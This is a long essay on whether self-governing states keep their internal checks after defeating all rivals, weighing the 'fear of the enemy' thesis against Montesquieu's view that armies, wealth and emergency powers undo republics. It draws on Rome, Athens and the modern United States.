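# Whether republics stay democratic after gaining decisive dominance over rivals

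## The question, its terms and the main cases

Political writers have asked since the second century BC whether a self-governing state can keep its institutions once it has beaten every rival able to threaten it. The usual warning is the Roman Republic, which destroyed Carthage, its old enemy in North Africa, in 146 BC. In 27 BC, the Senate gave the title Augustus to the victor of a long series of civil wars, and he became in effect the first emperor. Athens, by contrast, opened its offices and law courts to poorer citizens during the fifth century BC while it was building an empire around the Aegean Sea. The University of Vermont's *Athenian Democracy*, a set of course notes, begins from this overlap. Because popular rule ended in one city and widened in the other, the order of events alone does little to answer the question.

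### What counts as staying democratic

A republic is a state whose rulers hold office under law and answer to other bodies or to citizens. It need not be a democracy. For example, nobles ran the Republic of Venice for centuries.

Democracy is a stricter standard. *The Democratic Institutions of the Roman Republic* (Matsusaka, 2025) defines it as a system in which a sizeable cross-section of the population exercises power by choosing officials and policies in regular, free and fair elections. This definition suits modern states but fits Athens badly, because the Athenians filled most of their 700 or so administrative posts by lot. *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)* (Carugati and Ober, 2024) uses a looser standard, "basic democracy", which means collective self-rule by a large and socially mixed citizen body that has the right to seek security, prosperity and freedom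 from tyranny, and the capacity to achieve them. Neither is a modern liberal standard. Women could not vote in Athens or Rome, and both cities had slaves.

Scholars still disagree about whether Rome counts as a democracy. Matsusaka thinks it does. Every adult male citizen, including freed slaves, could vote, with no property test. Voters elected all the regular magistrates, and only their assemblies could pass laws. But Romans voted in groups that each cast a single vote, and the groups were far from equal. The assembly that elected the two consuls, the annual heads of the government and the army, had 193 groups. The cavalry and the richest class held 88 of the 97 votes needed for a majority. In the other main assembly, the population of the city of Rome had four votes out of 35. Matsusaka answers that this second assembly passed essentially all the laws, and that the United States Senate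 and Electoral College also weight citizens unequally.

Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, lists the historian Fergus Millar among those who think Rome deserves serious consideration as a democracy, and the political theorist Bernard Manin among those who say flatly that it was not. The Greek historian Polybius, who studied the Romans after they took him hostage in the second century BC, thought that even a Roman could not say whether the system was monarchic, aristocratic or democratic.

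The question applies to Rome whether or not the Republic counts as a democracy. For Rome, "staying democratic" has to mean that those in power remained answerable to others who could stop or remove them. A consul in 200 BC was answerable in this sense, while Augustus, for practical purposes, was not.

Internal checks are the arrangements that let one part of a state stop or remove another: elections, courts, legislatures, term limits, rival offices, and the ability of officials or soldiers to refuse an order. Rome had many such checks. Magistrates served in pairs or larger boards, usually for one year and without immediate re-election, and ten tribunes could veto what other officials did. Polybius thought the parts of the Roman state restrained each other so well that the others would block any one that sought supremacy. Fifth-century Athens had far fewer checks, at least over its citizen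 Assembly. Officials faced an examination when they left office, but Carugati and Ober stress that no other institution could check the Assembly's power to make law. Broad participation and strong checks are therefore different, and a state can gain one while losing the other. Athens became more democratic but lost a check around 462 BC, when the reformer Ephialtes stripped an old aristocratic council of its powers.

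Democratic erosion is a lasting weakening of elections, civil liberties or internal checks, whether or not it ends in one-man rule. This excludes emergency powers that lapse with the emergency, such as those of the early Roman dictators, who served for six months at most. Some political scientists use the term only for damage that an elected president or prime minister does on purpose. The wider definition is necessary for Rome because the senators who killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC held no such office.

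Foreign conquest is separate from democratic erosion, but it still matters here because dominance over rivals is supposed to prevent it. Lane (2026), in *The Death of Athenian Democracy?*, distinguishes between democracy as independence from foreign rule and democracy as the inclusion of citizens. A state can lose one without the other. Macedon crushed the Athenian army in 338 BC, yet the citizens kept their broad franchise until a second defeat in 322 BC brought a garrison and an oligarchy.

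A state has decisive dominance when no foreign rival can threaten its survival or block its main aims. This is a weaker condition than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes in discussing advanced AI. Bostrom's term means technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", whereas a state can have decisive dominance without being able to rule the world.

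### Four changes that tend to arrive together

In *Catiline's War*, written in the first century BC, Sallust gives what became the standard Roman account of the Republic's decline. He says that after Rome had defeated great kings and mighty peoples, Carthage had perished, and all seas and lands lay open, fortune turned cruel, and leisure and wealth became a curse. This is a poor diagnosis because it fails to separate at least four changes that could affect a republic's checks in different ways.

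Winning a long struggle takes armies, money and trusted commanders, and states bend their rules to get them. The Romans waived the age limit for the consulship so that Scipio Aemilianus could take over the siege of Carthage in 147 BC. This kind of harm begins while the enemy is still fighting, and it leaves behind a precedent and often a very popular general when peace comes.

The loss of the rival comes last, and it changes people's motives. Sallust claims in *The War with Jugurtha* that before Carthage fell "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state", and that nobles and commons turned on each other once that fear had lifted. But the same loss might help a republic, because a government with no dangerous enemy has less excuse for secrecy, conscription or emergency powers.

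Ruling an empire creates posts with huge power over people who have no vote. Sallust complains that a handful of men controlled the treasury, the provinces, the offices and the triumphs, while ordinary citizens endured military service and poverty. His complaint is about who controlled the empire, and it would apply even if Carthage had survived. Julius Caesar was able to bring an army into Italy in 49 BC because he held a command in Gaul. In Athens, empire had nearly the opposite effect, at least for a time. Carugati and Ober find that rents and tribute from the empire paid for democratic institutions and helped to justify them to rich Athenians who might have preferred another kind of government.

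A republic can grow rich through trade, without ruling any subjects. Greek writers of the fourth century BC blamed wealth for the decline of Sparta, which defeated Athens in 404 BC and then lost its power fairly quickly. Xenophon complained that Spartans who had once feared being caught with gold now boasted of it. Polybius expected something similar of any state that reached "uncontested sovereignty" and stayed prosperous for long. In Lane's account of his argument, citizens would live more extravagantly and compete more fiercely for office, until flattered and resentful crowds refused to obey anyone. But money can also give poorer citizens the time to take part in politics. Athens began paying jurors under Pericles, its leading politician of the mid-fifth century, and according to the University of Vermont notes, pay for public service did more to further democracy than any other single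 reform.

The cases are useful partly because they combine these four elements differently. Athens had an empire and its revenues while Sparta and Persia were still dangerous. After 403 BC, without its empire, it recovered as a centre of trade and kept its democracy for about eighty years. The United States lost its main rival in 1991 without fighting a final war against it or annexing its territory. Rome acquired all four within little more than a century, which makes it the most dramatic case and the hardest to interpret.

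### The comparison that a causal claim needs

Saying that supremacy caused erosion means that the republic would have kept its checks for longer, or in better order, without supremacy. Nobody can observe that alternative, so historians have to infer it.

The Roman Republic's decline after it destroyed Carthage in 146 BC is weak evidence that supremacy caused the decline. By then the Republic was, on the traditional dating, more than 360 years old and had been at war for much of that time, so whatever ended it was bound to follow some great victory. The 119 years after Carthage fell also included a revolt by Rome's Italian allies, who wanted political rights, and several large slave risings. Supremacy may have contributed to some of these troubles and had nothing to do with others.

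Carugati and Ober's work on Athens shows a more careful way to identify causes. They conclude that it took a combination of three causes to bring down Athenian democracy, which fell in 411 BC and again in 404. The first was military disaster, which preceded both collapses, but Athens had come through other grave defeats with its democracy intact. The second was oligarchic sympathy, which was common among the elite throughout the fifth and fourth centuries and so was not enough on its own. The third, which they consider the deepest, was an Assembly that could not bind itself to keep its own promises. That fault went back to the founding of the democracy almost a century earlier, so it cannot by itself explain the date of the collapse. Judging the effect of supremacy likewise requires looking for republics that became dominant and kept their checks, and for republics that lost their checks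 without ever becoming dominant.

The choice of counterfactual also matters. Carugati and Ober criticise the "simplistic counterfactual" that follows from the Athenian historian Thucydides, in which Athens wins its war and keeps its democracy if only Pericles lives longer. That story obscures the institutions that were failing. A counterfactual in which Rome spares Carthage in 146 BC is open to a similar objection. By then, Carthage had spent half a century under a treaty that barred it from making war without Roman permission, and Rome had already broken Macedon's power and taken much of Spain. Sparing the city would have preserved a rival of sorts, but Rome would still have had its earlier victories, its existing provinces and most of its wealth. The counterfactual therefore tests only the effect of losing a rival, and it tests that weakly if nobody feared Carthage any more.

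Without supremacy, a republic might also have fallen to a rival, which would have left it much worse off than facing an equal. When Athens surrendered in 404 BC, the Spartan general Lysander surrounded the citizens' assembly with soldiers, and the assembly handed power to thirty aristocrats friendly to Sparta. Any harm that supremacy does has to be weighed against the chance of such a defeat.

Good institutions may themselves produce supremacy, which further complicates the question. Polybius set out to explain how the Romans had subjected nearly the whole inhabited world in under fifty-three years, and he gave much of the credit to their constitution. If he was right, republics that become dominant start with unusually good institutions, and some of their later decline might be only a return towards the average. Dominance and decline might also share a cause, such as fierce competition for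 glory among leading men, which could drive conquest abroad and, later, violence at home.

### The main cases in order

| Period | Position | How complete the dominance was |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 479–404 BC | Leader, then ruler, of an Aegean empire | Partial. Sparta and Persia both remained dangerous, and Sparta won in the end. |
| Rome, 202–146 BC | Victor over Carthage, Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom of Syria | Growing. Each war removed a major power. |
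| Rome, 146–27 BC | Master of most of the Mediterranean | Close to complete within that region. Wars went on along the borders and inside Italy. |
| United States, 1945–49 | Sole possessor of nuclear weapons | Brief and partial. Soviet armies held eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. |
| United States, from 1991 | Strongest state by a wide margin after the Soviet collapse | Large but limited. Russia kept a nuclear arsenal able to destroy American cities, and China later grew into a rival. |

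The date when Rome's dominance began is open to argument, which matters for any account that ties Roman decline to the end of fear of its rivals. In Polybius, the general Scipio Africanus promises his men command of the world before the battle of Zama in 202 BC. Walbank (1964), in *Polybius and the Roman State*, finds that Rhodian and Syrian envoys addressed the Romans in similar terms in 190/89 BC, more than forty years before Rome destroyed Carthage.

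Only Rome after 146 BC comes near the full definition of decisive dominance, and only in its own region. The United States is the nearest modern example, but on a strict reading it has not held decisive dominance, because it has been exposed to nuclear attack since its rivals built nuclear weapons. Political scientists call its position after 1991 unipolarity, meaning that one great power was far stronger than the rest. By Forethought's figures, the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and more than half together with its allies.

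### Three answers

One answer is that a republic needs a dangerous rival, because fear of the enemy (*metus hostilis*) keeps citizens united and leaders restrained, and because rulers who need people to fight and pay taxes have reason to grant them rights in return. Another is that the harm comes from the armies, distant commands and spoils that a state acquires on its way to dominance, which ambitious men can then turn against its institutions. A third, opposed to both, is that foreign danger does the harm and dominance reduces that danger, since constant danger can produce what the political scientist Harold Lasswell called a garrison state, in which specialists in violence take control.

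## The view that a republic needs a rival

The belief that a dangerous enemy keeps citizens united is older than Rome's wars with Carthage. Plato wrote that the Athenians, facing a Persian invasion they could not escape, willingly obeyed their officials and laws and lived in great friendship. Aristotle thought that war forces people to live moderately. Zecchini (1995), in *Polybios zwischen metus hostilis und nova sapientia*, traces the Roman theory of fear of the enemy back to Greek remarks like these. Sallust did more than any other Roman writer to turn such remarks into an explanation of Rome's history.

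### Sallust's three versions

Sallust wrote three historical works between about 42 and 35 BC, while Rome was again in civil war. In all three he treats the fall of Carthage as a turning point, but he explains its importance differently each time.

The earliest, *Catiline's War*, is about a nobleman's failed plot to seize power in 63 BC. Sallust writes that the early Romans behaved well by nature more than by law, and competed for glory in battle. He does not credit fear of Carthage with anything. In his account, conquest then brought leisure and wealth, and greed followed. He is vague about the order of events, putting love of money before love of power in one chapter and ambition before greed in the next. He also says that the vices grew slowly, and that everyone began to rob and pillage only after the general Sulla took control of the state by force in 82 BC. Someone who read only this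 book would conclude that money and armies had ruined the Republic.

In *The War with Jugurtha*, Sallust claims that fear of Carthage had kept Rome's nobles and commons from turning on each other. He adds that the nobles had the advantage in the quarrel because they were better organised, while the strength of the commons was scattered among many. Generals shared the spoils of war with a few friends, while powerful neighbours drove the parents and small children of serving soldiers from their homes.

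Sallust's *Histories*, which survive only in fragments, contain the most developed version of this view. Sallust says that discord is as old as the Republic and comes from human nature, because people always struggle for freedom, glory or power. After the Romans expelled their last king, Tarquin, the nobles ruled fairly only while they feared an attack by him and were fighting a hard war with the Etruscans. They then treated the commons like slaves and took their land. The quarrel lasted until the second war with Carthage (218–201 BC), in which Hannibal invaded Italy. In his account, Rome was at its most harmonious between that war and the last war with Carthage, which began in 149 BC. Once Carthage was destroyed, the Romans were free to resume their quarrels.

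Paleo‐Paz (2023), in *‘Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean’*, finds that Sallust dated the start of Rome's civil conflict earlier in each successive work, until he treated it as a permanent danger that only an outside threat could hold off. On this reading, no law or institution keeps the Senate and people together, and the Romans cannot count on always having a suitable enemy. Fields (2008), in *Sallust, Jugurtha, and the Metus Hostilis*, reads Sallust more hopefully, as urging the Romans to recover by their own virtue the harmony that fear had once produced.

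The version in the *Histories* is the strongest of the three because it covers the quarrels before Carthage fell as well as those after. It also predicts that conflict at home will fall when danger rises and return when danger passes. But Sallust's narrative fits this prediction badly. He says the commons rebelled partly because they had to fight in and pay for continual wars, so Rome had plenty of enemies at the time but no harmony. A defender could answer that those enemies were too weak to threaten the city's survival. That may be right, but showing it requires a measure of danger that is independent of the harmony it is supposed to explain, and Sallust does not give one.

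### The argument in steps

Sallust asserts that fear restrained the Romans but does not spell out how. The reasoning seems to be this:

1. While a dangerous enemy is waiting, a divided state may fall, and then every faction loses.
2. Leaders know this, so they do not push their quarrels far enough to endanger the state.
3. Once the enemy has gone, faction costs less, because whoever wins at home can enjoy the prize in safety.
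4. Ambition and greed, which were there all along, then have little to hold them back.

Rehman (2021) adds in *Metus Hostilis* that Roman citizens fighting for survival against Hannibal watched foreign policy closely. Their descendants had less reason to, which made it easier for a few men to take control of foreign policy. He thinks competition with China could discipline the United States in a similar way.

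Some factions gain when a foreign enemy wins. The Athenian oligarchs of 404 BC came to power because Sparta had won. Thucydides describes the same problem in the civil war on the island of Corcyra in the 420s BC, during the long war between Athens and Sparta. The democrats could call in the Athenians and the oligarchs could call in the Spartans, so the foreign war made the fighting at home worse. This is awkward for Sallust, because he modeled his account of civil strife on Thucydides', as Meister (2016) points out in *The Fall of the Roman Republic*. Fear of an enemy unites a state only if no important group would rather have the enemy's help than live under its opponents at home. The Romans may have met that condition in their wars with Carthage, but many Greek cities did not.

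If a rival makes leaders hold back, the best evidence should come from the half-century before 149 BC, the period Sallust praises. In 187 BC, members of the Scipio family, which had produced the general who beat Hannibal, faced trial over embezzlement and corruption in a war against Syria. According to Zecchini, the Scipios then had good reason to attack another general, Manlius Vulso, for the shameless luxury of his triumph. Leading Romans fought each other bitterly, but with prosecutions and speeches, and none marched an army on the city. Fear of Carthage may have kept the contest within those limits, or the courts and elections may have done so on their own.

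Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how frightened the Romans still were. *Carthago Delenda Est* (Vogel-Weidemann 1989) gives some reasons for worry. The treaty of 201 BC had made Carthage pay Rome a yearly indemnity for fifty years, and by 151 BC at the latest that hold on the city was about to end. Excavations suggest that the Carthaginians fully developed their harbours only in the last fifty years before the city's destruction. Polybius gives fear as a reason for the Roman decision to go to war. But the historian W. V. Harris, whom Vogel-Weidemann quotes, sees no strong reason to think that Rome's leaders believed the war was defensive. And Zecchini finds that after the peace with Syria in 188 BC the Romans generally believed that supremacy over the world had passed to them. Some senators probably feared what Carthage might become, but it is harder to believe that this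 fear restrained the whole nobility for fifty years.

### Polybius on peacetime

The last step, that ambition goes unchecked once the enemy has gone, conflicts with Polybius, who explains in *The Histories* how each part of the Roman state needed the others. A consul in the field relied on the Senate for his army's grain, clothing and pay, and the Senate could replace him when his year was up. The people ratified or rejected his treaties, and he had to account to them for his conduct when he left office. Ordinary citizens were careful not to offend senators, who supervised a vast number of public contracts and supplied the judges for most major civil trials.

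Polybius agrees with Sallust about the effect of danger. When a common foreign threat forces the parts of the state to work together, he says, they compete to meet the need and carry out decisions promptly. Once the threat has passed, he thinks, success often makes people idle and arrogant. The remedy is the power the parts always have to block each other. Each keeps within bounds because it dreads interference from the others. In this account fear still restrains the powerful, but they fear other Romans, so the system does not need a foreign enemy.

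Later in the same book, Polybius makes the gloomier prediction that long supremacy ends in decline. He adds that the citizens will call the result freedom and democracy, although it will really be mob rule. The two passages seem to contradict each other. *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* recounts one solution, proposed by the scholar Cuntz in 1902, that Polybius added the predictions of decline after the political violence of 133 BC. According to Zecchini, scholars now agree that the passages are compatible, because the first concerns the medium term and the second the long term. Rome has what he calls antibodies against the dangers of supremacy, but they eventually stop working.

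Polybius therefore offers little support for the view that a republic needs a rival. He thought that a well-designed state could do without one for some time, and he blamed its eventual decline on wealth and competition for office. If Zecchini is right that Polybius wrote this part of the work between 168 and 152 BC, he also expected that decline while Carthage was still standing. A weakness of his theory is that he never says how long the remedy should last, so a republic that corrected itself for ten years and one that did so for three hundred would both confirm it.

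### Nasica, Cato and the case for sparing Carthage

Ancient writers also claimed that Scipio Nasica, who had twice been consul, had seen the danger in advance. The elder Cato, a senator in his eighties, went to Carthage on an embassy in about 152 BC and came back urging its destruction. He is said to have shown the Senate some fresh figs and said they had been picked at Carthage only three days before. One modern scholar, F. J. Meijer, concluded that the figs must have come from Cato's own estates near Rome. Nasica opposed Cato.

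The biographer Plutarch, whom Rehman quotes, says that Nasica thought success had made the Roman people reckless and unwilling to accept the Senate's control. He wanted fear of Carthage to remain and hold them back "like a bridle". He thought Carthage suited this purpose because it was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong for the Romans to despise. But nobody could be sure that Carthage would stay at that level, and Cato argued for destroying it because he feared it would not. The fear that makes a republic behave well may also lead it to destroy its rival.

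Historians disagree about whether Nasica ever said this. Vogel-Weidemann reports that Matthias Gelzer, who first studied the question at length, accepted the debate as a real clash of principle. Wilhelm Hoffmann and Klaus Bringmann think that hardly anyone could have argued this way as early as 150 BC, and that a later author, perhaps the Greek philosopher Posidonius, made it up. In an ancient summary of Livy's history, Nasica makes the much more ordinary argument that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war and should do nothing rash. Polybius, who was alive at the time and knew leading Romans, also describes a disagreement in the Senate, but it was about how the war would look to foreigners.

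The ordinary version is more believable, because the other fits too neatly with what happened afterwards. The other also has a suspicious parallel in Appian, a later Greek historian, who says an earlier Scipio wanted to spare Carthage in 201 BC so that a rival would keep the Romans sensible. Zecchini suspects that someone invented this story to give Nasica's position a precedent in his own family. If the argument about fear dates from after the Republic's troubles had begun, it may still be correct, but it was not a prediction that events confirmed.

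The story survived anyway. The Christian bishop Augustine wrote *The City of God* after the Goths sacked Rome in AD 410, partly to answer pagans who blamed Christianity for the disaster. In the first book, he praises Nasica for seeing that security was an "enemy of weak minds" and that fear would be a good guardian for the citizens. He says events proved Nasica right, since riots and then civil wars followed the fall of Carthage.

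In the second book Augustine draws a harsher conclusion from Sallust's *Histories*. Sallust had written that greed and ambition increased after Carthage fell, and Augustine replies that they must have been there already if they could increase. He argues that the early Romans behaved well only out of fear, and stopped when the fear did. This suited Augustine, who wanted to show that pagan Rome had never been virtuous, but it is also a serious problem for anyone who recommends a rival as a cure. On his account, a rival postpones the trouble but never improves the citizens, so they are no better prepared when it disappears.

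### Was moral decline a literary convention?

Ancient historians expected to explain political failure by bad character, and Sallust arranged his material to fit that expectation. *Cycles of History*, a conference paper, argues that he always thought the Romans were prone to faction, but idealised their early history in *Catiline's War* so that 146 BC would look like a clean break and Catiline would look worse by comparison. Sallust also complained about greed, though Rehman notes that he had himself been accused of extortion as a governor in North Africa.

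Ancient writers disagree about when Rome's decline happened, which is a further reason for doubt. Zecchini reports that Livy and an earlier historian, Piso, blamed the army that came back from Asia in 187 BC for bringing foreign luxury to Rome, while Valerius Maximus put the start of loose living at around 200 BC. Sallust dated the decline from 146 BC and the worst of it from Sulla's victory more than sixty years later. A decline whose proposed dates range over more than a century is not much use for testing what caused it.

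But the complaint had some basis. The Romans passed laws against expensive dinners in 181 and 161 BC, so people were worried about luxury well before Carthage fell. Sallust also raises questions of fact rather than character, such as whether soldiers' families lost their farms and who received the spoils. These matter more to the survival of a republic than how lavishly young nobles dined.

### The bargain over military service

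Another version of the view doesn't depend on morals. Rulers who face a dangerous rival need people to fight, work and pay taxes. Those people can refuse, or threaten to, until they get something in return. When the rival disappears, the rulers need them less and have less reason to keep their promises to them.

The best Roman example is in the fragments of the *Histories*. Sallust says that the commons, crushed by debt while they paid for and fought in constant wars, took up arms and occupied two hills, the Sacred Mount and the Aventine. They won tribunes of their own and other rights. Roman tradition put the first of these walkouts in 494 BC. It worked like a strike, because the nobles had enemies nearby and could not fight them without the men on the hill. The wars gave the commons both a grievance and a way to press it. This may be why constant war and domestic conflict went together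 in early Rome, which the theory of fear has trouble explaining.

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth apply this idea to a much longer period in *Forged Through Fire* (2016). They argue that elites have shared power with ordinary people mainly when they needed their help in war, and that democracy was liable to break down once that need passed.

One objection is that rulers can often get soldiers without granting rights in return. Prussia and Russia filled large armies in the eighteenth century with conscripts who had no vote. People have also won rights without offering military service, as women in New Zealand did when they gained the vote in 1893. Carthage is an even harder case for the theory. Polybius says that it relied on foreign mercenaries while Rome relied on its own citizens, so if rulers trade rights for military service, ordinary Romans should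 have had more power than ordinary Carthaginians. Yet he reports that by the time of Hannibal's war, the common people had the main say in Carthage, while the Senate still had it in Rome. He may have exaggerated, since he disliked popular rule and thought it helped to explain why Carthage lost.

Military need therefore has to combine with something else, most likely organisation, to give soldiers political power. The men who walked out of early Rome could act together, close to the city, at a moment when the nobles could not replace them. By contrast, Sallust complains that after 146 BC the commons still carried the burden of military service but were too scattered to resist the nobles. Rome had lost its great rival but still needed soldiers to hold its empire, and the soldiers had no way to turn that need into political power.

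A state can also face a frightening rival but need few soldiers, for instance if it relies on nuclear weapons or a small professional army. Its leaders should still behave well if the theory of fear is right, but under the theory of the bargain, its citizens have already lost much of their leverage, whether or not the rival survives.

Rights may also outlast the need that produced them. The tribunes kept their powers for centuries after the walkouts, and by then those powers had supporters with their own reasons to defend them. But soldiers do not always defend the rights that earlier soldiers won. Sulla's troops helped him destroy the power of the tribunes. In a speech that Sallust wrote for the consul Lepidus, set in 78 BC, Lepidus asks whether the troops had really gone to war to destroy a power that their own forefathers had established.

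### Fear can also protect rulers

Plutarch's Nasica wanted fear of Carthage to restrain the people in particular, so that they would accept the Senate's control. Sallust's period of harmony may also have favoured the nobles. By his own account, the commons got their tribunes by quarrelling with the nobles, and the war with Hannibal ended the quarrelling. It may have ended because both sides gave up unreasonable demands, or because the weaker side dropped reasonable ones. Paleo‐Paz cites the scholar Daniel Kapust, who thinks Sallust himself saw some value in conflict, provided it stayed within limits.

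So unity in the face of danger is not good evidence that internal checks are working. If a court never rules against the government and an assembly never votes a proposal down, their members might really agree with the government, or they might not dare to object. The Greeks knew this too. Zecchini points out that Plato, who praised the effect of the Persian threat on Athens, also wrote that a tyrant must keep starting wars so that people will go on needing him.

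Zecchini's other example comes from a history of Sicily that Diodorus used, probably by Philistus. Its author held that citizens will accept tyranny in place of freedom only if they fear an enemy. He had in mind Syracuse, which was a democracy until 405 BC, when Dionysius I made himself ruler as a Carthaginian army advanced across the island.

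## The view that the means of supremacy undo the republic

Dionysius was helped by his office as well as by the citizens' fear. The Syracusans had made him general with full powers, and he used the post to raise the soldiers' pay and obtain a bodyguard. Some writers think such tools of power explain the loss of republics better than any change in what citizens fear. A state wins and keeps supremacy with armies, foreign revenue, exceptional powers and secret agencies, and ambitious people can use all of them against its institutions, whether or not a rival survives.

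### Montesquieu's explanation of Rome

The classic statement comes from the French philosopher Montesquieu, in *Considerations on the Causes of the Greatness of the Romans* (1734). While Rome ruled only Italy, he argues, a soldier remained a citizen. Each consul raised a new army for his year in office. The Romans normally recruited only men with enough property to have an interest in preserving the city, and the Senate could watch the generals. Once the legions crossed the Alps and the sea, they had to stay for several campaigns in the countries they were conquering. The soldiers gradually lost the outlook of citizens and placed all their hopes in their general. The generals saw their own strength and stopped obeying. Rome could no longer tell whether a commander in a province was "its general or its enemy".

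His other cause is the growth of the city. Once Roman citizenship meant a share in ruling the world, Rome's Italian allies fought to get it, and the Romans conceded it. The new citizens brought their own local interests and powerful patrons. Ambitious men packed the assemblies with outsiders, until nobody could be sure whether the people had passed a law. The voting system was partly at fault, because citizens had to come to Rome to vote. But Montesquieu concludes more generally that the laws that help a small republic grow are not suited to governing what it acquires.

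Sallust praised Rome's harmony in the years between Hannibal's war and the last war with Carthage, but Montesquieu distrusts that kind of harmony. He thinks Rome's nobles and commons had always quarrelled and were bound to, since men so bold in war would never be meek at home. He says a state that calls itself a republic has no liberty if everyone in it is quiet. He compares true political union to music, in which dissonant notes contribute to the harmony, and the unity of a despotism to dead bodies buried side by side.

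The rule about quiet states is too strong, because citizens may also be quiet when they are content. Still, his argument changes what historians need to explain. If the quarrels were there all along, the loss of an enemy cannot have started them. But the two sides could do each other more harm once their leaders commanded armies.

He also dates Rome's corruption earlier than Sallust does. David Lowenthal, who translated the book, points out that Montesquieu calls the war with Antiochus of Syria its true beginning. That war ended in 188 BC, more than forty years before the Romans destroyed Carthage. An early start favours his view over Sallust's, although he may have taken the date from Livy.

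Lowenthal also notices a tension in the argument. Montesquieu advises a wise republic to stay as it is and avoid exposing itself to good or bad fortune. Yet he also seems to think that good laws will drive a small republic to conquer until it is too large to remain one. He expected this to happen to the canton of Bern, which he believed was growing stronger in secret, but French troops occupied Bern in 1798 before his prediction could be tested.

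### Long commands and personal armies

The first mechanism begins with distant wars. These last longer than one campaigning season, so the government leaves the same commander and soldiers in place. The soldiers come to depend on him for pay, loot and perhaps land when they retire, and he becomes used to governing without supervision. If the government then tries to recall or prosecute him, his soldiers have more to lose from his fall than from the republic's. Montesquieu thought Sulla made this much worse by giving his men their fellow citizens' land, which taught later soldiers to hope for the same.

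If this view is right, the danger should grow as commands get longer and soldiers depend more on their general. It should appear during the wars of conquest, before the last rival has gone. It should also appear in states that have no supremacy over their rivals, as it did in France in 1958. France had recently lost a war in Indochina when officers fighting another long war, in Algeria, rebelled and helped to bring down the Fourth Republic. The country remained a democracy under a new constitution. In 1961 four generals in Algiers also defied the government, and they failed partly because many conscripts refused to follow them. Montesquieu would have expected that, since the conscripts were going home soon and had no reason to tie their future to a general.

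The theory of fear predicts instead that a general with a devoted army will hold back while a dangerous enemy remains, and will become a threat once that enemy is gone. A coup or march on the capital during a serious foreign war would be evidence against this theory and for Montesquieu's.

### Foreign wealth and the price of office

Conquest can also change who wins elections. It makes some citizens far richer than others, and they spend part of their wealth on winning office. Their competitors have to match them, so campaigns cost more. Candidates who borrow are ruined if they lose and need a profitable post to repay their creditors if they win. Montesquieu feared the ruined as much as the rich, because he thought a man who had lost a great fortune would try anything. To show how quickly Roman spending grew, he cites a house that Cornelia bought for 75,000 drachmas and the general Lucullus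 bought shortly afterwards for 2.5 million.

He also repeats a story from Cicero's letters about the consular elections of 54 BC. The sitting consuls promised to support two candidates. In return, with 400,000 sesterces at stake, the candidates were to find three priests and two former consuls who would vouch for a law and a Senate decree that did not exist. These invented measures concerned the troops, money and officers that the consuls would have as provincial governors. So the corruption at home was partly a way to get the means to rule abroad.

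If this view is right, the harm should begin when foreign revenue reaches private hands, even if the state still has a frightening enemy, and should last as long as the revenue does, even after expansion stops. Revenue that reaches the public treasury should do less damage, which would fit Athens, where tribute helped pay for democratic institutions. But merchants can buy votes too, so evidence that rich men bought office does not show that conquest was to blame.

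William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, gave this argument a modern form in January 1899. The United States had just beaten Spain and was taking over the Philippines and Puerto Rico. Sumner called his lecture *The Conquest of the United States by Spain* because he thought the Americans were adopting Spain's ideas about empire. He said that Spain had as much self-government as any country in Europe at the start of the sixteenth century, but then acquired America, fought France for world dominion, and ended up with absolute monarchy and bankruptcy.

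Sumner's Spanish comparison is looser than he makes it sound. The king's supporters defeated the rebellious towns of Castile in 1521, before much American treasure had arrived, so colonial wealth cannot explain that defeat. But the towns had rebelled partly over taxes for the king's ambitions abroad, which is closer to what Sumner had in mind.

Sumner believed that plutocracy, or rule by the rich, was the great enemy of democracy and that expansion would strengthen plutocracy in four ways. It would create openings for corrupt deals, both in the colonies and at home. It would distract people from what the rich were doing. Public money would go to "a few schemers", and the debt and taxes would weigh most heavily on the poor. This version of the argument does not require the empire to make a profit, since the money comes from taxpayers at home. If it is right, the problem should get worse as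 military spending rises, even if the colonies run at a loss. One difficulty is that the largest American fortunes of the time came from railways, steel and oil, and plutocracy was already strong before the country had any significant overseas colonies.

### Emergency powers and secrecy

In a crisis, a legislature may give one person powers that it would normally refuse. By the time the crisis passes, the powers have become familiar, and the next leader can cite them as a precedent. Montesquieu describes how Rome had divided power among many officials, none of whom held enough of it for the people to get used to him. The Romans then gave Pompey one special command after another, against a rebel general in Spain, the pirates and King Mithridates, and put him in charge of the grain supply. The tasks were real, but the habit of giving them all to the same man harmed the republic.

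The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had worked for President Kennedy, applied a similar idea to the United States in *The Imperial Presidency* (1973). Preston (2023) recounts in *The Emperor Is Dead—Long Live the Empire* that Schlesinger wrote the book in five months, alarmed by the war in Vietnam and the Watergate scandal. He argued that presidents had pushed Congress out of its constitutional role in war and foreign policy, a process that began in the Second World War and sped up in the early Cold War. He objected that presidents no longer had to account for how they used their power, not that the presidency was strong.

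In *The Imperial Temptation*, a later essay in The New Republic, Schlesinger explains why this happens mainly in foreign affairs. Members of Congress and judges trust their own information and judgment on domestic matters but generally not on foreign ones, so they hand power to the president. Until the 1940s they took much of it back afterwards. Congress was so strong in the decades after the Civil War that Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, described the system as "congressional government". In the 1930s it passed neutrality laws that Franklin Roosevelt could not stop. But Schlesinger says that since the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Americans have believed they are in constant international crisis, and a wartime arrangement has become almost permanent.

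The economist Robert Higgs calls a more general version of this pattern a ratchet. According to Coyne and Hall, in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), he holds that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but often stays larger than it was before. Testing the theory therefore requires comparing the years before and after a crisis, since a wartime peak alone shows very little about what remains. Schlesinger's own examples show that the growth can be largely reversed, because Congress recovered much of its power after the Civil War and the First World War.

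This mechanism is harder than the others to separate from foreign danger. If Congress defers because its members feel threatened, executive power should decline once a state has beaten every rival. Schlesinger gives a reason to doubt this in his later essay, where he blames a "global and messianic" foreign policy, meaning that a country that thinks it must save the world will always find an emergency somewhere. On that reading, presidential power should rise and fall with the range of a country's commitments abroad, and victory over the main rival might change little.

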